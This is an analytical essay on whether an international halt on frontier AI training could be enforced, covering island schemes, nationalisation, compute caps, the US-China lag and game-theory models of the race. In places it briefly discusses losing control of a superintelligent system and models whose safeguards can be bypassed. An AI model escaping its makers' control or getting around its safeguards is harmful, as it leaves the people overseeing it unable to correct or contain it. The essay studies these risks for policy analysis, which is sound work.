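# Getting China and Other States to Give Up AI Supercomputers: The Enforcement Problem

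## Island schemes, nationalisation and compute caps

A few companies build the most capable AI models, known as frontier AI, by training them on clusters of many thousands of specialised chips. Some researchers and campaigners fear that this work will produce superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. They propose three main ways to prevent this. A government could close the companies or nationalise them. Under an island scheme, several governments could confine the work to one guarded facility and ban it everywhere else. Finally, the law could cap the computing power, or compute, that anyone may use.

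Island schemes, nationalisation and compute caps all depend on what other countries do. If the United States closed the laboratories of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, one of the largest in China, would keep running (the site is covered in *Geopolitics of AI*, from Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that counts AI chips and models). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. So even if Washington switched off every AI chip in the country, more than a quarter of the world's supply would still be working. Closing the laboratories would not switch off the American chips either, because Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably goes to users other than the frontier laboratories.

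Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of those laboratories, also argues against acting alone. He wrote on 6 December 2026 that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He put the chances of China's joining at "very low", then added "but we should try" (AsiaOne, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*, 2026). Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, adds the requirement that the freeze be verifiable.

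### The island

The island idea comes from an essay that Ian Hogarth published in the Financial Times in April 2023. Hogarth had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic, and later that year he chaired the British government's taskforce on foundation models. He used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself and can transform the world around it. He compared AI regulation with biology, where governments very strictly regulate experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and have at times halted them, while new drugs go through clinical trials under an ordinary regulator. Hogarth wanted God-like AI to be regulated like the virus experiments, and narrow, useful systems like new drugs.

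In Hogarth's thought experiment, experts trying to build God-like AI work inside a highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks. All other attempts to build such a system become illegal. A system may leave the island for commercial use only when it is provably safe. Hogarth modelled the institution on Cern, the European particle physics laboratory, because an intergovernmental body runs it and nobody there works for profit.

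The exit condition would be hard to meet. Hogarth himself described alignment, the work of making AI systems hold to human values, as essentially an unsolved research problem, so systems might stay on the island for decades. The ban everywhere else, which is the part of the scheme that needs enforcing, would have to last just as long.

Hogarth was fairly relaxed about China. He reported that American and European researchers often worry that China will build superintelligence first if they fall behind. He thought the Communist Party, given its record of controlling companies for the sake of "stability", would be unlikely to let one of them build something that could become more powerful than Xi Jinping. He also thought that American and allied sanctions on advanced chips left China in no position to race ahead of DeepMind or OpenAI. Both are forecasts of how China would behave anyway, and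 neither gives anyone a way to make it stop. The Party might still build superintelligence in a state laboratory even if it forbade private companies to do so, and China might still build it after another country does. Hogarth conceded that his remedies would take "an extraordinary amount of coordination between labs and nations", and he thought governments could intervene by controlling access to frontier hardware.

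Six months later, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed an institution based on the island idea. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. The consortium would have four defining features, and the paper describes the weak points of each.

Signatory states would outlaw any training run above a set size outside the consortium and require cloud-computing companies to block such runs. The authors suggest a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Another version has two thresholds, where runs above the lower one must be reported and audited, and runs above the higher one are illegal by default. Both versions assume that the amount of compute remains a good guide to a model's capability. The authors say the limit will have to come down as methods improve.

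The consortium's staff would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and rebuild them in forms that people can interpret and bound. They would move to more capable models only after proving the current ones safe. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that this approach carries a "safety tax", because where developers compete, less safe systems are often more capable and easier to sell. They also warn that a technique that gets the same ability out of a smaller model could, if it leaked, make the largest models outside the consortium much stronger. The consortium would therefore have to vet its safety research before sharing it, even with member states.

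The third feature is security, which means air gaps, background checks, compartmentalised research teams and the threat of prison for disclosure, all in a neutral country such as Singapore. Concentrating the work would probably slow it, since many groups trying different approaches tend to learn faster. The proposal also allows for a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories instead, though this would weaken control somewhat.

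Finally, the consortium is collective, and its members share the scientific and economic gains. Because including everyone conflicts with keeping secrets, the proposal combines broad participation in the ban with narrow participation in the research. That may be sensible security, but most members would have to give up frontier development in return for promised benefits from a facility their own scientists may never enter.

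Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility aside, but they sketch a path in which the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced development impose national bans, which then lead to a treaty. Until the last state with a large stock of chips joins, the consortium has the same problem as an American closure.

### Nationalisation

A government can control an AI company without owning it, for example by deciding which models the company can release. It may also hold shares and leave every decision to the managers. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay in The Cairo Review, argues that the useful questions are who has custody of a model, who may use it and who has the final word on its release. Seizing the company is the most extreme option in a range of forms of state control.

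The essay lays out a likely American path along that range. The first step is visibility, through reporting duties, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters. The second is conditional permission, which gives officials a say over risky training runs and releases. The third is operational integration, with classified development and secure facilities for chosen models. Outright nationalisation becomes a serious option only if those steps fail or a crisis occurs. By the time of the essay, the United States had taken two measures, neither of which involved a transfer of shares. An executive order gave the government 30 days' access to new models before release, on a voluntary basis and without any licence. Washington had also temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 over a reported way to bypass its safeguards.

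China already has more control over its AI laboratories, so it has less reason to nationalise them. The essay describes China's approach as "state steering", in which Beijing directs private laboratories through model registration, procurement, party channels and the allocation of compute. A formal takeover could drive away the engineers those laboratories depend on. To enforce a halt, a government must be able to order a laboratory to stop and find out whether it has obeyed, and it doesn't need to own the laboratory to do either.

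Much of the 2026 debate about ownership has other aims. In June President Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a related plan for a public wealth fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, and notes that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, argues that if investors abandon the two companies, the government should turn their research arms into something like national laboratories and run their computing as a public utility. It would limit training according to its cost and public benefit and give up the pursuit of AGI. That might well slow frontier development, but the purpose is to keep useful AI going as a public good.

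In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues for nationalisation on the grounds of danger, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Adam Thierer argues the opposite in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He sees demands for central management as a recurring response to powerful technologies, with safety as one of several standard justifications.

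A nationalised laboratory can keep racing. The Cairo Review lists a Chinese breakthrough and military dependence on frontier models among the events that might push Washington towards a takeover, and either would be a reason to go faster. The same essay warns that each country tends to interpret the other's controls as preparation for military use. Chinese analysts already see Anthropic engineers working inside the National Security Agency as evidence of such preparation, and American analysts often treat Chinese laboratories as effectively state property. A takeover that Washington meant to slow development could therefore look to Beijing like the start of a weapons programme, unless Chinese inspectors could verify that the machines had stopped.

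### Compute caps

A compute cap limits the computing hardware that AI companies use but leaves the companies where they are. Developers use this hardware to train models and to run them. In training, a cluster processes a huge body of data, often for months, and repeatedly adjusts the numbers that make up the model. In running the model, which engineers call inference, the hardware uses the finished system to answer questions or carry out tasks.

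The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, or floating point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. The data behind Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* counts a combined multiplication and addition as two. Where a developer publishes no total, Epoch AI estimates one, for instance from the hardware and how long it ran. According to Our World in Data, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate so far, about 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and since 2010 the size of notable training runs has multiplied by about 4.3 every year. GPT-6 Astra's estimate is about 940 times the limit that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested in 2023. About half of the notable models have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones, so a cap that relied on what companies choose to publish would miss them.

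Hardware has a speed, which engineers measure in operations per second, or FLOP/s. The two quantities are related simply:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × speed of each chip (FLOP/s) × share of that speed achieved × time in seconds

Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in a number format common in training. If a developer gets 40% of that, 100,000 H100s need about nine months for a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's, and 1,000 need about a month for a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A law can therefore cap the total computation in a run, the speed of a cluster, or both. The lower the cap, the smaller the installations that inspectors have to find.

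Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match their computing power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the 15 million total needs an estimated 10 gigawatts or more of power, about twice as much as New York City. At that average, 100,000 H100-equivalents draw roughly 70 megawatts, and 1,000 draw less than one megawatt.

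*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons for regulating chips, even though knowledge is what makes a model work. Large clusters are detectable, because they fill big buildings and use a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable, because a supplier can refuse to hand them over, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to withhold. Compute is quantifiable, so parties can write a number into a law and measure against it. Finally, very few firms can make the hardware.

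A single AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and that Nvidia's designs supply over 60% of total compute. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. The data centers are more scattered. Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) reports that just over 60 very large sites, three of them in China, were running or under construction in July 2026 and account for roughly 27% of deployed AI compute. Monitoring only these sites would therefore miss most of the world's AI compute.

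A cap on training also leaves the running of models unrestricted. Li calculated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, rose 4.6-fold in a year while compute rose 2.6-fold. Many chips can both train and run models, so a data centre that exists to serve customers could switch to training a forbidden model, and nothing about the building would reveal the change.

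### The links in enforcement

All three schemes need the same sequence of steps to succeed abroad, and the consortium paper provides a first version of most of those steps.

Every state with enough chips for a forbidden run has to join the consortium. In 2023 there were few such states. Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 actors worldwide, and probably about 30, could assemble the compute for a leading model. To persuade states to join, Hausenloy and colleagues would offer them a share in the consortium's benefits.

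Members must then declare their data centres and the chips inside them. Draft treaties differ on how small a cluster must be to go unreported.

Other members have to be able to check those declarations. For this, the consortium paper relies on cloud companies, which already track the size of their customers' jobs, and on states verifying one another's enforcement. That works tolerably well for a private company under a government that wants the rule kept. But if the government itself wants the forbidden model, the company keeping the records answers to the government being checked.

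A state must also be unable to hide a second set of machines or buy one. To prevent both, Hausenloy and colleagues propose a directory of chips and export controls on chips, their designs and the equipment that makes them. The directory would have to include chips already sold, which nobody was tracking when they wrote the proposal.

A violation also has to hurt the violator. The only penalty the paper names for a state is those same export controls, which would hurt a country that imports its chips and has few in stock. Huawei already makes AI chips in China, and its share of world compute, though small, is growing. A state that has enough hardware for a forbidden run loses very little if others refuse to sell it more, at least until the run is over.

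## What a halt by one or two countries achieves

If the United States closed its frontier AI laboratories for good and every other country carried on, a dangerous capability that American developers would have reached first would instead arrive when the nearest follower reached it. The halt would delay that capability by the follower's lag in reaching it. Today's lag is only a guide to the delay, because the gap may widen or narrow before then. If the United States only paused, the delay would be the length of the pause or the follower's lag, whichever was shorter.

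### The arithmetic of delay

Let *a* be the number of months the leader would have needed to reach the capability, *L* the follower's lag in months, and *s* the follower's speed after the halt as a fraction of its speed before. At its old pace the follower has *a* + *L* months of work left, so:

delay = (*a* + *L*) ÷ *s* − *a*

If the follower keeps its pace, *s* is 1 and the delay equals the lag, *L*. For example, if the lag is seven months and the leader would have reached a capability in month 12, the follower reaches it in month 19, seven months later than the leader would have without the halt.

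If the follower has been copying the leader and can manage only half its old speed alone, its 19 months of work take 38, and the halt gains 26 months. That estimate is probably too high, because the follower can keep copying the leader's existing models, if they stay on sale, until it has matched them. In that case it spends 7 months catching up at full speed and 24 months on the remaining 12 months of work, so it arrives in month 31 and the halt gains 19 months.

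With a lag of seven months throughout, the delay in months comes out as follows:

| Months the leader would have needed | Follower keeps its speed | Half speed after matching the leader's last models | Half speed from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| 12 | 7 | 19 | 26 |
| 36 | 7 | 43 | 50 |

Slowing the follower helps far more when the dangerous system is years away than when it is close. A halt by one country therefore gains least if superintelligence is near, which is awkward for anyone who wants an American halt for that reason.

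The best-known estimates assume that a halt doesn't change how fast the developers behind advance. They come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up "likely in a couple of years". The paper adds that nobody knows how far the current frontier is from superintelligence.

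### How far behind China is

MIRI's figure of six months fits the measured lag fairly well. Epoch AI's index uses the results of many tests to estimate each model's capability and each test's difficulty together. American developers have made every model at the frontier of that index since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a similar method to test DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026).

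In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, and some observers concluded that China had caught up with the United States. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means building the visible part of a website. More careful comparisons still found a lag. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) calculated a provisional score for K3 on Epoch AI's index that fell between those of two American models from 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that the lag was six months, with four as the minimum. The post added that the gap was fewer months than before but that "the months are denser now", meaning that each month of lag covers more progress than it used to. Denser months don't, however,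 give people any more time to do safety research or negotiate a treaty.

The lag also depends on the skill. K3 led the field in front-end coding but solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a Chinese model from June matched an American one from six months earlier overall, and one from four months earlier at hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also saw the hacking gap shrink. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, where the institute had measured six to ten through most of 2025. (Open-weight models are those that anyone can download and run.)

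K3 did much worse than the leading American models on harder hacking tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. The institutes also gave the models 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models took full control of the target in an average of 20 tasks, and K3 did so in none. If the concern is advanced hacking, a general index may therefore understate the lag.

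The gap looks tiny when measured by performance instead of time. Stanford HAI wrote in its 2026 index that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the difference as 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. The formula above requires the time the follower needs to catch up, which these figures don't give. Near the top of a test, gaining a few points may take half a year. A developer can also train specifically for a popular test, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

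### Unreleased models

All these comparisons rely on models that outsiders can test. For a halt, the date that matters is when a laboratory first has a system, which may be long before it sells it. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but its employees had access to a version from 24 February. Laboratories may now be holding back more. scaling01 suspects that American companies kept their best models private in the summer of 2026 because the law on releasing them was unclear.

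The delay from a halt depends on how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, which people often confuse with how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. scaling01 estimated that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview about 8.6 months after Mythos Preview's launch, while the overall Chinese trend pointed to 11 months. Counting from February adds about six weeks, for a total of roughly ten to twelve months, though the February version may have differed from the one Anthropic launched. These forecasts are based on trend lines and have wide margins. Chinese laboratories may also have unreleased models, which would shorten the lag.

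Chinese models showed little sign of catching up further in the autumn. In September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Kimi K3* listed scores of 53 and 44 on the firm's index. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported in December that K3's successor trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points. If an American halt began now and Chinese developers kept their pace, a delay of six months to a year seems a reasonable estimate. MIRI's figure is at the low end of that range.

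### Who has the compute

The lag could change after a halt if the follower were short of hardware. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) uses Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers to put the United States' share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. In October 2025 the counts were 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined. Together these are less than a tenth of the 15 million that Epoch AI estimated for the whole world a few months later, so they describe a sample of large, known machines. Epoch AI's broader figures, 72% for the United States and about 10% for China, are a better guide to how the world's total is divided.

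China's 10% share of the 15 million H100-equivalents is 1.5 million. If Chinese developers put a tenth of that into one training run and got 40% of the chips' rated speed, they could match the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra in about six months. They would need more for the experiments that come before such a run, and no single company owns all the chips. Still, China's small share slows its developers but doesn't put a frontier model out of their reach.

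The same calculations make MIRI's estimate for a joint American and Chinese halt less reliable. By Epoch AI's figures, about 18% of the world's compute has gone to other countries, which is more than China has. American companies probably own much of it, and the US government could order them to stop using it for training. The European Union also plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, according to Abecassis and colleagues. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, one site could handle a training run as large as GPT-6 Astra's.

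So the couple of years seems to come more from a lack of effort than from a shortage of chips. scaling01 notes that Europe has the money and talent to compete but has shown no serious interest. An American and Chinese halt might create that interest, because whoever carried on would soon have the best models in the world. Developers elsewhere could also start from the Chinese open-weight models. The estimate therefore holds only if the other countries go on behaving as they do now.

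### Reasons a halt might gain more

A halt by American developers would slow Chinese ones, which depend on them in several ways. The best documented is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model or, in a looser form, uses the stronger model to grade the weaker one's work. Anthropic has repeatedly said that it traced distillation campaigns to Chinese laboratories. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did so badly on the hardest hacking tasks. If copying helps less with the hardest skills, Chinese developers may lag further behind in dangerous capabilities than in ordinary ones.

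It is much harder to estimate how much a follower would slow down. scaling01 found that since about the autumn of 2025 Chinese laboratories had improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis' index, despite having less compute. Copying might explain this, but following is also easier than leading because the leader's work shows which directions are worth pursuing. The finding may also overstate Chinese progress, since the index uses well-known tests that are easy to train for and scaling01 looked at the two Chinese laboratories that had risen fastest. Nobody has measured what those laboratories could do with no leader to follow, so the half speed in the worked example is an assumption and could be much too high or much too low.

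Washington can also get some of this benefit while American laboratories stay open. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, and listed chip export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes.

China still depends on foreign chips, but less than it did. The food-delivery company Meituan released a model called LongCat 2.0 in June 2026, and within the month it was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, reports that Meituan trained it entirely on Chinese chips. One good model doesn't prove that Chinese factories can supply the whole industry. But Gul mainly argues that dozens of Chinese companies now build competitive models, so China would stay near the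 frontier even if one or two of them failed. Losing American help would have to hurt nearly all of them to change the date by much.

Supporters of a unilateral halt also hope that it would open negotiations. By giving up something valuable, the United States would show that it took the danger seriously, and China would have less reason to fear an American superintelligence. No leading country has ever stopped frontier development, so this is untested, but the American reaction to the Chinese model K3 suggests otherwise. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks saw the model as a warning that America could lose the race and used it to argue for a hands-off approach to regulation. Chinese officials might likewise see an American halt as a chance to take the lead. Even if they did want to talk, the two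 governments would have to reach an agreement before China closed the gap and had the most capable models.

### Reasons it might gain less

A halt closes laboratories, but researchers and money can still move abroad. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or currently working in a country other than the United States and China. They want middle-sized powers to "call home" some of these people for a joint frontier project. The count doesn't measure how many would move, but an American ban would remove the main reason to stay, at least for those who care most about building frontier models. The Next Web reports that migration of AI talent to the United States had already fallen by 89%.

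The Next Web puts private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. If a tenth of the American money went abroad, it would be more than twice what private investors put into Chinese AI. These figures understate China's resources, because Abecassis and colleagues expected nearly $100 billion of Chinese spending on AI infrastructure in 2025. American investors would probably also find it easier to move to Europe or the Gulf than to China. Moving money and staff would therefore speed up third countries most, and it could considerably shorten the couple of years that a joint American and Chinese halt is supposed to gain. Foreign developers could also buy the chips that American laboratories stopped buying, unless export controls prevented it.

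Stopping alone would also weaken America's bargaining position. Scher and colleagues accept that even a mutual agreement would cede America's technological lead. The United States would at least get a Chinese halt in return, whereas by stopping alone it would give the lead away and have less to offer later. It would keep one good source of leverage, because it would still own most of the world's AI chips and could start again. But the threat to restart is credible only while the hardware works and the engineers are still around, and it contradicts the promise to stop for good.

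It also matters who reaches the dangerous capability. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack networks. Several of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, and CAISI points out that anyone who runs such a model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards. If the United States halted, the capability could therefore arrive half a year later in a form that anyone can download.

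### What nationalisation can do by itself

Nationalisation would help most with the race inside the United States. According to Gul, the frontier is largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and each has to worry that the others will get ahead if it pauses for safety. A single owner could remove that worry. But a government that wants to stay ahead of China can slow down only by as much as its lead. With a seven-month lead, it could spend up to seven extra months testing its most dangerous system and still finish first.

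State ownership might also lengthen the lead. A government could impose military-grade security on the laboratories, making trained models harder to steal, and take the best models off the market, making them much harder to distil. These measures would push the follower towards the half-speed case, but withdrawing the models would also end the revenue and public benefit they now bring. The US government could do both without owning the laboratories.

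No American owner could give orders to Moonshot or Meituan, or take back a Chinese model that people around the world have already downloaded. Engineers can also resign from a state laboratory as easily as from a private one, and if the government has banned the work they want to do, some will look for it abroad.

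## Why Washington and Beijing refuse, and what could change that

An American ban cannot close Chinese laboratories, so a lasting halt requires both governments to agree. People who think they never will usually argue that each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Whether it describes the AI race depends largely on how dangerous the two governments believe superintelligence is.

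### The race at two levels of danger

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, presents a simple model in which two countries each choose to halt or to race. If both halt, each scores 0. If either races, one of them builds superintelligence and may lose control of it, which is equally disastrous for both. If that country keeps control, it gains as much as the other loses. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first.

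Suppose that winning is worth 10 points, losing costs 10, and a loss of control costs each country 90. If both governments put the chance of losing control at 5%, the average scores are as follows, with the American score first:

| | China halts | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US halts** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

A country that races alone has a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 90, for an average of 5. The United States does better by racing whether China halts (5 instead of 0) or races (−4.5 instead of −14), and the same is true for China. So both race and end up with −4.5, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both halted.

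Now suppose that both governments put the chance of losing control at 20%:

| | China halts | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US halts** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **US races** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

Racing while the other country halts now scores −10, which is worse than a joint halt, so neither government wants to break one. But neither will halt alone, because if the other country races, halting scores −26 and racing too scores −18. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. A joint halt and a joint race are both stable, so each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

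The only difference between the tables is how dangerous the governments think superintelligence is. The game changes at this point:

tipping point = value of winning ÷ (value of winning + cost of losing control)

With the scores above, the tipping point is 10 ÷ 100, or 10%. The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued online that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". Ash's figure is right only for someone who thinks the harm from losing control would be no greater than the benefit of winning. According to the essay, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10% or more, but neither runs a government. One reader objected that a ruler might hope superintelligence would cure ageing in time to save him, which would make winning worth more and raise the tipping point.

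Both governments have to believe the risk from AI is high enough to justify stopping. If Washington puts the risk at 20% and Beijing puts it at 5%, China will race whatever America does, and America will race too because it expects this. An American president who became convinced of the danger would still need to convince Xi Jinping.

The danger also depends on how the countries race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can finish sooner by taking fewer safety precautions. Each team's score is its skill minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins. In one version, no team knows any team's skill, including its own, the range of skill equals the range of safety levels, and every team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The chance of disaster is then 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If two teams consider losing only half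 as bad as a disaster, the chance falls to zero. The model is deliberately simple and gives the teams no option to stop, so these percentages illustrate only the direction of each factor's effect.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two hostile teams know each other's skill, because a leader with a close competitor cuts corners to stay in front. Inspectors should therefore check whether a country has stopped without revealing how near it was to finishing.

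### How much trust a halt needs

In the assurance game, a government should halt if it is confident enough that its rival will too. The confidence it needs follows from the same scores:

confidence needed = (chance of keeping control × value of winning) ÷ (chance of losing control × cost of losing control)

A government that puts the chance of losing control of AI at 20% needs to be at least 44% sure that its rival will comply before it agrees to a deal. At 12% it needs to be 81% sure, and at 50% only 11%. Governments that see less risk therefore need better inspections.

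*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also describes an assurance game, though for different reasons. It argues that rational states would rather not race if they could trust each other to hold back. It accepts two assumptions that supporters of a race usually make: the first country with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and states act rationally to survive. A nuclear-armed rival would then have reason to attack the leader's data centres before the system was ready. A system able to defeat a superpower's forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own democracy.

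In their example, mutual restraint scores 10, racing alone 2, a joint race 1 and restraint alone 0. With those scores, a government does better to hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. They infer that inspections can be far from perfect and that enforcement may hardly be necessary. That conclusion relies heavily on the gap between 10 and 2, which they chose as an illustration. They also give an example in which restraint fails. If the United States saw a 10% chance of losing control of its own system, it would still build it if it saw a 20% chance that China would otherwise build one and considered that outcome just as fatal.

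Another objection is that superintelligence may not bring a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If he is right, winning the race is worth less, so a smaller danger is enough to make a joint halt stable. However, the paper warns that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make states quick to attack in a crisis.

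Inspection can also help when the governments see little danger. In the 5% table, a country that secretly breaks a joint halt scores 5. If inspectors catch it early enough for the other country to rejoin on equal terms, it scores −4.5. A country therefore no longer gains by cheating once the chance of being caught exceeds about 53%. But a cheater with several months' head start would keep part of its advantage, so inspectors would have to be quick as well as reliable.

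The threat to resume racing also weakens as superintelligence gets closer. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose their pace each round until one succeeds. Cooperation is easier to sustain if careful development is profitable in the meantime, and if success in any given round is unlikely, because a cheater then faces the consequences for longer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms control deal would be very unstable near superintelligence because "breakout" would be too easy. The model partly supports him, since a deal should be easier to keep if the countries make it early.

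### When one country is ahead

The two tables treat the countries as equals, but American developers are six months to a year ahead. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give the leader a better chance of winning and assume that a country which wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both countries race, and the winner takes everything, their formulas imply that the leader should halt, even alone, once it thinks a catastrophe would be about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. If the leader does halt, the follower should keep racing unless it thinks a catastrophe would be at least about 3.6 times as bad as winning is good.

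Between those two figures, the leader halts and the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". The leader can be careful because it will probably win anyway, but the follower's best chance of overtaking is to cut corners. As the follower, China would therefore need to fear superintelligence considerably more than America does before it chose to stop.

Roussel and colleagues think that governments' fear is rising, and cite President Biden's 2023 executive order, that year's Bletchley summit on AI safety and the safety institutes that followed the summit. Much of that evidence is now out of date. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

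### What Beijing wants

Chinese leaders do talk about losing control of AI. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, he said the two countries should guard against the technology's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua is the state news agency, so its report reflects how Beijing wanted the world to see its position. But Xi could say the same whether he put the danger at 2% or 40%, and the tables show how much the difference matters.

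China may also have less interest in winning the AI race than American politicians assume. Rendall and colleagues write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that it focuses more than the United States does on spreading AI through its economy. If so, a ban on frontier training that still allowed ordinary uses would slow China's growth relatively little. But some Chinese companies do want superintelligence. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to develop it, with more than $53 billion of investment. Beijing has not stopped him, and the chips used for ordinary AI can also be used to develop superintelligence.

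The military threat from an American superintelligence could persuade China either to join a halt or to build its own system. According to Katzke and Futerman, Chinese strategists want each nuclear power to remain vulnerable to the other's weapons. An American superintelligence that could find and destroy Chinese missiles would end that balance. A joint halt would remove this threat only if China could verify that the United States was complying.

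Another obstacle, according to *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), is that China will not accept a slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place. The tables leave this out, because they score a joint halt at 0 for both sides. At a 20% risk, racing against a halted America scores −10 for China. If China scored a joint halt at −12, because it would be stuck behind the United States, it would break the agreement despite its fear of superintelligence. Fear of an American victory is a separate problem. If losing subtracts 50 points instead of 10, and a joint halt again scores 0, the halt remains stable, but China needs to be 71% sure of American compliance instead of 44%.

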